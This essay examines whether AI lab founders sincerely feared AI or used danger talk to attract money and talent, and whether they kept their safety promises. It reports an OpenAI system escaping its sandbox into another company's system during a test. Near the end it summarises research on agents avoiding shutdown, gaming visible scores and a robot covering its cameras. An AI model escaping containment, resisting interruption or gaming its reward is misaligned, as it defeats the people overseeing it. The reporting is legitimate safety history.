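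The journalist Garrison Lovely tried a different test in Obsolete. He reasoned that if talk of extinction helps technology companies, the heads of the largest ones should promote it most. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk was the only current head of a big technology company Lovely found who had explicitly said that AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang said AI was no different from a microwave oven, though his company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips used to train large AI models and had risen about eightfold in value in two years.

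This is good evidence against the claim that frightening people is profitable for any company that sells AI. It doesn't show that fear was useless to a new laboratory with no products. One of Lovely's readers objected that companies may choose the message that suits their strategy. Microsoft could profit both from defending open-source software through its subsidiary GitHub and from its partner OpenAI's argument that the most powerful models were too dangerous to release. That might explain why Nadella was calm and Altman alarmed in 2023, but it can't explain statements from 2015, when OpenAI was promising to share its work and Microsoft had not yet invested in it.

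Lovely also asked an employee of one of the AI companies whether the founders meant what they said. The employee, who had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings," replied, "Usually it's quite a genuine concern." The employee is anonymous and not neutral, but had heard what the founders said in private.

### Why a sincere person might hedge

DeepMind's founders had to keep the respect of other researchers. In their 2015 essay, Hassabis and colleagues recalled that some had been "very skeptical" of the company from the start. In 2011, Legg had called serious study of AGI's risks "fringe". DeepMind was trying to hire those researchers, so it had good reason not to sound alarmist.

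AI researchers had also promised too much before, and money and interest had dried up as a result. The essay declared these periods, known as the "AI Winter", over. Anyone who remembered them might play down how soon human-level AI would come, even while privately hoping to build it.

Google's ownership of DeepMind may also have made Legg more guarded. He gave his blunt answers when DeepMind was a small independent company, and when his name next appeared on a text, a much milder one, he worked for a large public company. Lovely lists investors, lawyers and regulators among the pressures on AI founders as their companies grew, along with superiors in DeepMind's case.

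Fear of starting a panic is the most interesting motive, because Legg described it himself. In 2011 he feared that late alarm could set off an arms race. Someone with that fear would want people to discuss the danger early and calmly, which is roughly what Hassabis asked for in 2015. At a public lecture in London that November, Hassabis said he'd had a long chat with Stephen Hawking, who was "quite reassured" by the end of it. Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, also reports him saying that the problems were "much more prosaic at the moment" and that it was easy to get carried away with science fiction.

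Hassabis was sharper about other people's warnings. International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* reports that he rebuked Musk and Bill Gates, saying it wasn't helpful for people to comment on "something they actually know very little about". Yet by two accounts Hassabis was the first to tell Musk to worry about AI, which would mean he was publicly calming a fear he had helped to start.

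The sincere reading could become impossible to refute if blunt warnings count as sincere and mild ones as sincere but hedged. It is testable only if it implies that the founders were more worried in private than in public. There is a little evidence of this at DeepMind. In the London lecture, Hassabis only hinted that openness might have limits, saying that DeepMind published almost everything but that this "may not always be the case". Two months later, he warned Musk by email about the risks of open-sourcing AI.

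Suleyman may be another example. According to Mallaby, Google's safety board met once, in 2015, and Suleyman told the board that people who lost their jobs to AI would come after the people who made it with pitchforks. Eric Schmidt of Google replied that new jobs always appear. A year later Suleyman told a conference that large-scale replacement of workers was "many decades away". He may have thought the backlash was decades away too, but he sounded much more worried in the meeting.

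### Legg's 2028 and Hassabis's "many decades"

Timelines are a sharper test of hedging because Legg put numbers on his. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. DeepMind's later public statements seem to imply longer timelines. In the last column of this table, a generation means 25 years and "many decades" means at least 30 years.

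| When | Who | Time to human-level AI | Rough date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | 2028 |
| 2015 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman | "a generation of talented researchers" | About 2040 |
| November 2015 | Hassabis | "many decades away" | 2045 or later |
| December 2016 | Suleyman | At least a couple of decades | 2036 or later |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "just a few years", maybe within a decade | By 2033 |

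A straight line between Legg's figures for 2028 and 2050 gives about an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2045. Hassabis's "many decades" therefore had only about one chance in five of being right by Legg's numbers.

One innocent explanation is that Hassabis and Legg were talking about different things. In the remark quoted by TweakTown, Hassabis said "any kind of technology that we need to worry about" was "many, many decades away", and he might have meant something far beyond human level. But this doesn't explain the London lecture, where he applied "many decades" to "human-level, general artificial intelligence", the same threshold as Legg's. The exact words are weak evidence, though, because Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet* covered what seems to be the same event and reported the estimate as "at least a few more decades". Suleyman's estimate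 the next year, in Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016), was shorter still.

A better explanation is that Hassabis and Legg disagreed. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), Hassabis says, "Obviously I didn't know it could be done in my lifetime." He was 39 when he gave the lecture, so that uncertainty would fit "many decades" well. But he was speaking with hindsight, soon after winning a Nobel Prize.

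The joint essay is harder to explain, because Legg put his name to it. Its "generation" of work implied a date about twelve years later than his own median for human-level AI. He might have changed his mind since 2011, or let his co-founders choose the wording. The two dates are also more compatible than they look, since his figures left more than a one-in-four chance that human-level AI would come after 2040.

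At least one journalist thought Hassabis expected faster progress than he let on. In a profile quoted by 9to5Google, the journalist called Hassabis's plan for an ethics board inside Google "one strong indicator" of this. Hassabis laughed and said, "We're still playing Atari games currently." But someone who thought people should prepare decades ahead would also want an ethics board.

Hassabis probably did expect AGI later than Legg did, and he may have picked the longer end of his own range when he wanted to reassure people. To show that he was misleading them, someone would need to find a much shorter estimate he gave privately at the time. The court papers don't contain one, but they contain very little from him on any subject.

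### What they said later

Hassabis's timeline shrank quickly. By May 2023 he thought human-level AI might be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). That is at least twelve years earlier than "many decades" had implied. AI had gone from Atari games to ChatGPT in the meantime, so an honest person could easily have changed his mind that much.

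Hassabis's view of regulation changed roughly on the schedule he had given. In 2015 he told the BBC that rules should wait for about a decade of practical work. In February 2025 he called for international rules and said that a race would make AI harder to keep safe (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). By July 2026 he wanted "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

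Hassabis also grew more hopeful. In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, Wilkins (2025) reported his claim that AGI would allow people to start colonising the galaxy in 2030. A salesman might say this, but so might anyone who really believed that AGI was close. In January 2025, Hassabis had doubted that any laboratory would reach AGI within months and had criticised people who hyped AI for business reasons, as Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*.

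Altman's statements are more erratic. In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Legg signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought its lack of detail was a big draw, since it made the technology sound powerful without limiting what the signatories could do. Altman had not signed an earlier letter that asked for a six-month pause, and had criticised it for lacking technical nuance, although the statement he did sign had even less nuance and didn't ask him to stop anything.

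Six months later he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and predicted "the best world ever". This doesn't contradict the statement he had signed, because a person can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it. His remarks are much harder to reconcile with his 2015 post, which said that a good outcome was not the default. In September 2024 he published an essay about the coming age of AI that specified only one downside, disruption to jobs.

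Lovely thinks Altman began to play down extinction as OpenAI got closer to profit and Altman got closer to power. He allows that Altman's views might sincerely have changed, since ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, but he doesn't think this is much evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Hassabis had seen ChatGPT too, and he was still warning about safety in early 2025. New evidence about AI therefore doesn't fully explain why Altman said less about extinction, and the pressures on OpenAI probably contributed.

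In 2025 Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon", a line that TechRadar contrasted with the milder principles he published the next spring. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) was mostly hopeful but warned that a small group might end up holding power. That September he was blunt again. In *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, Scribner (2026) quotes him saying that AI could go "very badly" in two ways: humans could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. The first was his fear in early 2015, and the second was OpenAI's theme at its launch.

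In the meantime, one of OpenAI's systems had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, during a test and got into another company's system. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman calls this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. OpenAI paused training for two weeks afterwards. On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed and sarcastically wished there were someone who could do something about the pace of AI.

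The escape ought to worry a sincere person, and Altman expressed alarm within weeks of it. His incentives had also changed. Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for a slowdown too, so Altman no longer risked much by sounding frightened. But the idea that the warnings were only ever a sales pitch doesn't explain 2026 well, because OpenAI had a leading product and no obvious need to frighten anyone into buying it.

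Joint statements can also hide differences between their signatories. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman said less than two weeks before the post appeared that he and Brockman agreed handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards.

Suleyman never dismissed existential risk as completely as his best-known quotations suggest. In the 2023 interview in which he again called it a distraction, he also wanted to limit AI's ability to improve itself. Confino quotes him suggesting that this might need a licence, as work with anthrax or nuclear materials does. Self-improvement is the mechanism behind Bostrom's intelligence explosion, so Suleyman was taking seriously a large part of the risk he called a distraction.

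By September 2026 he was in charge of AI at Microsoft and had written an essay warning that AI companies might create something impossible to control, according to Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026). The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival 'silicon species'* (2026) explains that he meant an AI that could set its own goals, earn money and own assets. The headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quotes him on a "catastrophic threat to human civilization". In 2015 he had reassured people that AI was a tool under human control, but now he was arguing that companies must keep it that way. The essay also attacked Anthropic, a Microsoft competitor, so it served his employer too.

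### Why build it, then?

Many people doubt the founders' fears because they assume that nobody who thought AI might kill everyone would have built it. The usual reply is that someone else would have. Altman made that argument to Musk in 2015, and Krueger described "If we don't do it, somebody else will" as one of the industry's motives, along with making a lot of money. Krueger thinks the executives are scared, would like someone to defuse the race, and wrongly believe that nobody can. He argues that the race would have to slow down if nobody could get the huge numbers of chips it requires.

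Suppose a founder thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if he stays out and an 18% chance if he joins in and is careful. (The numbers are invented.) He should join, even though he would be helping to build something he thinks might cause a catastrophe. A founder can therefore build AI and still be afraid of it. But a founder who isn't worried can make the same argument just as easily, so it answers the charge of hypocrisy but isn't evidence of sincerity.

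The reply also holds only if the founder's own laboratory makes things safer, as Altman assumed in his email. Founders are poor judges of that, and if they misjudged it, they may have been vain without being dishonest.

A founder who builds AI only because others will should be willing to stop if the others stop. Altman and Brockman came close to saying this in November 2026, when they wrote that every leading laboratory should be willing to put human control ahead of building superintelligence. Such an offer is easy to make when nobody expects the others to accept it. The two-week pause in training was a sacrifice for OpenAI, though a small one.

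Mallaby sees the founders as "an enlarged version of all of us", excited by technology, scared of it and willing to take the risk, so he doesn't think worried people need a special reason to build AI. While researching his book, he found that people smiled and sometimes laughed as they lectured about the possible annihilation of humanity, which he attributed to the absurdity of the idea. He sees the case for being very worried, but says that emotionally he "just can't get there". Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first may have reflected a similar state of mind. A founder in that state would mean it when he said AI might be catastrophic, but he wouldn't feel the dread that might make him stop.

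Some people may believe AI is dangerous and not mind. Lovely reports that, according to several sources, Google co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". Krueger also told the committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. Neither Altman nor Hassabis has said anything like this in public.

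## Was the talk of danger a way to attract talent and money?

The founders could have been sincerely afraid of AI and still have found the fear useful. According to critics, a founder who warns that a technology could end the world also implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful. If he adds that people must act now, he implies that it is coming soon. An investor who believes him sees an enormous market, and a researcher sees work that matters more than a higher salary elsewhere. If the outcome depends on who builds the technology first, both also have a reason to choose his laboratory over its rivals. *The Psychology of AI Doom* describes that last step as a chance to "play savior" by calling competitors' AI dangerous and promising that one's own will be safe.

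Before 2018, nearly all of the founders' public statements put superhuman machines decades away. That is a poor pitch to a venture fund, which usually has to return its investors' money in about ten years. The idea that talk of danger was a way to attract talent and money fits Altman's "one algorithm away" much better than anything Hassabis told the BBC.

### Where the idea came from

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the idea its usual name, "criti-hype", in a 2021 essay, which he later discussed in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026). Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control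 ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors, meaning the overblown claim that Meta, Facebook's owner, can make people buy almost anything. A critic who believed that claim and warned the public about it would be attacking Meta while endorsing its sales pitch.

That critic might gain nothing from Meta's success, but a founder who warns about his own product is also selling it, so his motives matter more. In *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a Los Angeles Times columnist argued that the startups selling AI wanted people to fear it. The column appeared the week that Musk and hundreds of researchers called for a pause in AI development. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). They group people who predict doom with people who predict utopia, because both assume that AI is about to become immensely powerful.

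People who call the warnings a pitch may mean that the mission of making AI go well attracted staff and money, or that the founders invented or exaggerated the danger to attract both. The second claim needs evidence that the founders thought the danger was smaller than they said.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a later example of what such evidence might look like. OpenAI included a frightening story about GPT-4 in the model's system card, a document describing its training and failures, but left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped the model. The essay suggests that a company might do this because fear is "the best advertising money can't buy". Readers can compare that story with what happened. The warnings of 2015 were about the future, so only the founders' private opinions could show that the founders were exaggerating.

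### Recruiting for OpenAI

OpenAI's founders certainly meant their launch to recruit people. On 22 November 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, in an exchange reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He mainly wanted the messaging to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He also hoped to get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company, which he called the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

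Musk's draft from that morning contained the line about what "matters most to the best in the field", so Ben Thompson was right that people could read the announcement as a recruiting advertisement.

But Musk wrote nothing about danger in his opening paragraphs, and Altman added nothing about it when he revised them. They promised benefits for humanity, freedom from financial obligations and a future in which a few people don't hold all the power. Brockman had told Musk he would be comfortable with "a stronger message", yet the published text has only a mild passage about how much AI could damage society. If the founders thought fear of extinction would attract researchers, they didn't use it in this text, which was the obvious place for it.

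Both drafts also said that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version says instead that the work is difficult. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day, and that its people were cornering researchers at the NIPS conference. He thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he reported that the recruits were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

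OpenAI first offered each founding researcher $175,000. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 to each offer and asked them all to promise to ignore counter-offers. In February 2016, Brockman sent Musk these figures for comparison.

| Who | Yearly pay or offer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000 plus 0.25% in Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI, new recruits | $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
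| John Schulman, offer from DeepMind | $250,000 in total |
| Wojciech Zaremba, spoken offer from Facebook | About $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch, current pay at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow, current pay at Google | $165,000 plus $600,000 in stock |
| Apple, offers to researchers | $550,000 in cash |

Brockman valued 0.12% in Y Combinator stock at $125,000, which would make the founding team's share worth about $260,000 and their whole package about $535,000. Facebook had offered Zaremba more than twice that total, though not in writing. Schulman, however, may have given up no money by turning DeepMind down. He thought he could easily get DeepMind up to $300,000, but even that was far below what he received at OpenAI.

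The mission only partly made up for lower pay. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Goodfellow said money wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be able to afford a house near San Francisco. Musk answered, "Let's go higher." Two years later Brockman wrote that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp". He was reporting to a donor and had reason to boast, but the pay figures fit what he said.

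The mission attracted people who could have earned much more, but it is less clear how much of its appeal came from fear. Karpathy saw little threat from AI in the near future, so he must have joined mainly for other reasons.

Openness was another attraction. In an email of January 2016, Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short term "for recruitment purposes". He gave the danger as a reason to stop sharing everything later.

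### The billion-dollar figure

Musk thought Brockman's draft needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote, and he promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. OpenAI announced that figure but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

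The donors gave far less than the $1 billion pledged. In its 2024 account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk gave about $38 million, which brings the total to roughly $130 million, or 13% of the pledge. On a literal reading of his promise, Musk still owed about $870 million. But he stopped funding OpenAI after the fight over control, and he hadn't said when the money would be due.

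The best-documented exaggeration at OpenAI's launch was therefore about money. Musk chose the funding figure partly for how it would sound. A sceptic could fairly argue that a founder who exaggerated a budget might also exaggerate a risk, but the emails contain no similar discussion of how dangerous AI should sound. The closest is Brockman's 2018 list of ways to keep the "moral high ground", which includes work on safety. He wanted OpenAI to look careful, which doesn't require exaggerating AI's dangers. The released emails are only a selection, so they are moderate evidence at best that no such discussion took place.

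### What donors and investors wanted to hear

Donors to a non-profit get no financial return, so they need some other reason to give, and fear of extinction is a strong one. Musk and Open Philanthropy were already worried about AI, so talk of danger very probably helped OpenAI raise money from them, but OpenAI didn't need to invent anything to do so.

OpenAI's reputation for independence was also worth money, both to OpenAI and to Microsoft. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would evaluate Microsoft's software, help to "evangelize" it and take part in joint publicity, which Microsoft hoped would attract a new generation of developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the promotional clauses, and Musk remarked that it would be worth far more than $50 million not to look like Microsoft's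 marketing tool.

Investors seem to have cared most about how soon AGI would arrive. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might really come within ten years, and that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Two years earlier the public had mostly heard that AGI was "decades" away. The founders may have become more optimistic in the meantime, as Sutskever's 2017 memo suggests, but one would also expect shorter timelines in a sales pitch to people with money. That March, Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in investing for a return of up to fifty times their money, and that they seemed willing to do so "just for access reasons". Neither Brockman nor Zilis described an investor who was attracted by the danger.

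The founders' reputation also limited how they could raise money. In early 2018 OpenAI considered selling a cryptocurrency token, but gave up the idea after members of its safety team worried about unintended effects and Musk said the sale would cause "a massive loss of credibility".

Brockman may not have thought of safety as a way to raise money. Page Hedley, whom OpenAI hired in 2017 as its policy and ethics adviser, suggested that a coalition of laboratories might prevent an arms race. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a New Yorker interview in which Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Brockman had believed that fear brought in money, he would hardly have needed to ask. But this is only one side's memory of an old disagreement, and it makes Brockman look very interested in money.

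### DeepMind after the sale

Some of DeepMind's early money came from people who worried about AI, including Musk. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it covered the company's expenses, so DeepMind no longer needed outside investors, though it still needed researchers. Karpathy estimated DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at around $250 million, not counting computers, and noted that Google's parent company had earned about $20 billion that year.

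DeepMind's founders sounded calmer in public once they no longer had to raise money. This could be because they had played up the danger for investors, but the caution expected of Google executives explains it equally well.

The effect on recruitment is easier to judge. In 2015 DeepMind was competing so hard for researchers that Altman thought it was trying to kill OpenAI. If talk of extinction had attracted researchers, DeepMind's founders would have had good reason to continue it. Instead they played the danger down, and Suleyman did so at a machine-learning conference, in front of many people he might want to hire. Alarm probably made recruiting harder, at least among the researchers DeepMind wanted. That would also explain why OpenAI's announcement was so mild.

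### The "fear marketing" dispute of 2026

The accusation returned in September 2026, when AI companies had products to sell and far larger sums at stake. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

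According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". At the time, Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. Serazio (2026) made a similar case a month later in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*.

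Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He objected to what the warnings do for the industry, but didn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said. He thought they were wrong about the danger because, in his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does.

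Some investment analysts who cover AI companies agreed that the warnings could help. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that if AI is a serious threat, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. He also thought a company would want this attention before a share sale. The warnings couldn't have increased OpenAI's sales in 2015, when it had no AI to sell.

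Others disagreed with Singh. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said investors don't ask whether a company will end civilisation. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some feared that the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute everyone else's. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning might complicate the share sale.

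These are impressions, and they conflict. A better test would be to describe the same company to two groups of investors or job applicants, warn only one group that its AI could be dangerous, and compare how much they would invest, how many would apply and how capable they thought the AI was. The closest evidence is the 2025 review by Swoboda and colleagues, who found no sign that talk of existential risk had caused investment, but they didn't run such an experiment.

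Coxon had a good personal answer to the charge. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said that executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and that he heard the same people express fear. If he is right, their public statements are more likely to understate their beliefs than to exaggerate them.

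His sacrifice doesn't show that Hubinger, who stayed, was sincere. The best evidence for Hubinger's sincerity is the rest of his post, since few advertisers would announce that their company has no plan for making its product safe. He was also replying to a resignation, and Anthropic hadn't chosen its date. His estimate wasn't unusual either. Axios pointed out that Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance the year before that things would go "really, really badly".

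Reece (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic also planned to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks before a share sale partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing. Reece's reaction was "Yawn", which suggests that people can tire of fear even if it sells.

If the warnings were a marketing plan, they had damaging side effects. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes the laboratories as in "full panic" over public hostility to AI, while members of Congress from both parties called for controls.

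Scott Alexander, who had attacked OpenAI's plan in 2015, later defended the companies' sincerity. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. He also pointed to a record of an October 2013 debate about superintelligence that Amodei took part in before he had any job in technology. He added that Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024.

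Alexander called the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". He has strong evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't refute Singh's or Seymour's arguments, because an old and widely shared fear can still help to sell shares.

People might also exaggerate without deciding to. *The Psychology of AI Doom* describes people who made mild warnings about AI, won attention and praise for them, and became more alarmist over time. In 2014–2017, the founders mostly changed in the opposite direction. Legg and Altman both sounded milder once they had large laboratories to staff.

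## Were the safety promises kept, or were they safety-washing?

The founders' public tone changed with their circumstances, so many critics prefer to judge them by what their companies promised. By late 2026, most of the two laboratories' safety promises had lapsed or been scaled back. Critics call this safety-washing, but a promise broken in 2024 may be very weak evidence of what someone believed in 2015.

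### What the accusation means

Safety-washing means presenting an organisation as more committed to safety than its conduct shows. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment while saving money on laundry. Some people in AI ethics were using "safety-washing" by about 2018, and it spread in 2022 among people who feared superintelligence.

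*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) applies the term to AI companies that exaggerate their commitment to safety, which can create a false sense of security and make genuine efforts harder to see. One tactic it lists is passing off other qualities people want in an AI as safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for presenting an AI's greater capability as progress on safety.

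There is no agreed measure of how safe an AI laboratory is, so it is easier to check whether a laboratory kept its own promises. This works only if the promise was specific enough to break, keeping it meant giving something up, and there is a record of what the company did when it faced that choice. A broken promise becomes safety-washing if the company keeps taking credit for it.

The promise may have been empty from the start, or the people who made it may have meant it and given in later. They probably cared about it if they fought for it in private and lost, and probably never cared much if they dropped it as soon as it was inconvenient.

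### DeepMind's ethics board

The ethics board was the most specific safety promise of 2014–2017. Efrati (2014) reported it in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* on 26 January 2014, the day news of DeepMind's sale to Google broke. Ten days later, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what DeepMind was "so worried about" that it had insisted on one. They couldn't tell whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity, and they thought the lack of information encouraged gossip about robot armies.

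Later that year, Hassabis was still setting up the board, and he said in the profile quoted by 9to5Google that DeepMind was "on the first rungs of the ladder". Google kept the membership secret. Over three years, The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies about the board and got one answer on the record. At a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He added that the board was internal and discussed confidential matters.

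His biographer's account makes that answer hard to defend. Mallaby told Mounk that Google's safety board for DeepMind, which seems to be the same body, met only once, in 2015. He called the meeting a disaster because Musk chaired it and was behind OpenAI, DeepMind's new competitor. According to a passage from Mallaby's book quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, the meeting took place at SpaceX and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also attended. In Mallaby's telling, Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans, then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI.

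By the time Hassabis gave that answer, the man who had chaired the board's only meeting was co-chairman of a rival. Hassabis may have been thinking of confidential talks about a replacement, but he was still taking public credit for a safeguard that had stopped working. This is the clearest case of safety-washing by either lab in these years.

A secret board might still give its company good advice, but outsiders can't tell whether it does anything. Suleyman said publicly that he too had asked Larry Page why the members' names were secret, so keeping them secret was probably Google's decision.

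### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders kept pushing for outside control after the board failed. According to Mallaby, who obtained leaked documents, they spent three years secretly negotiating with Google in an effort called Project Mario. They wanted an independent board to have the final say over how Google released AI, but Google refused to let outsiders decide what happened to its technology.

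*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised a Wall Street Journal report on how the talks ended. DeepMind's managers had proposed several arrangements, including a partial spinout and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

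DeepMind's founders kept arguing for the board in private for years after the newspapers had reported it. This is some of the best evidence that they were sincere, because arguing in private did nothing for their reputation. They did have a selfish reason to want a spinout, since executives usually like to run their own company, but an independent board with the final say could have overruled them as well as Google.

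When Google refused, Hassabis stayed. Resigning would have been a stronger signal, though he may have thought DeepMind would be less careful without him.

DeepMind has since lost more of its independence. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive and that nobody would replace him. Three DeepMind engineers described this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google said Hassabis was moving to an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

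### Google's pledge on weapons

The founders had also made Google agree not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google publicly promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed both commitments from its AI principles in February 2025. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, wrote in a joint post explaining the new principles that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

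The 2018 promise was specific, and keeping it would have meant giving up military contracts. Google broke it openly, by changing the text, so it could no longer claim credit for the old version. The reversal came eleven years after Google bought DeepMind, when AI and world politics had changed a great deal. It shows that Hassabis was willing to defend in 2025 something close to what he had refused in 2014, but not that he was pretending in 2014.

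### The laboratories' early safety research

DeepMind also hired safety researchers and published their work. In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute studied a version of the off-switch problem. A program that learns by seeking reward might learn to avoid being switched off, because interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some standard learning methods don't have this problem in the long run, and showed how to change another that does.

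The next year a DeepMind team that included Legg published "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of eight small test environments. In some of them, the program receives one score while the researchers keep a second, hidden score that measures what they want. For example, a program might raise its visible score by wrecking something along the way. The team tested two of the best learning programs of the time, and neither performed satisfactorily. The tests let researchers experiment on a small version of the problem Altman had described in his 2015 posts.

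OpenAI started later. Karpathy said at its launch that it wasn't actively working on safety, but six months afterwards one of its researchers, John Schulman, was a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Three of the other authors, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at Google. They imagined a cleaning robot and asked how it might go wrong:

- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
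- It might cover its cameras so that it can't see any mess.
- It might need more human feedback than its owners have time to give.
- It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- It might apply habits it learned in a factory to an office, where they are dangerous.

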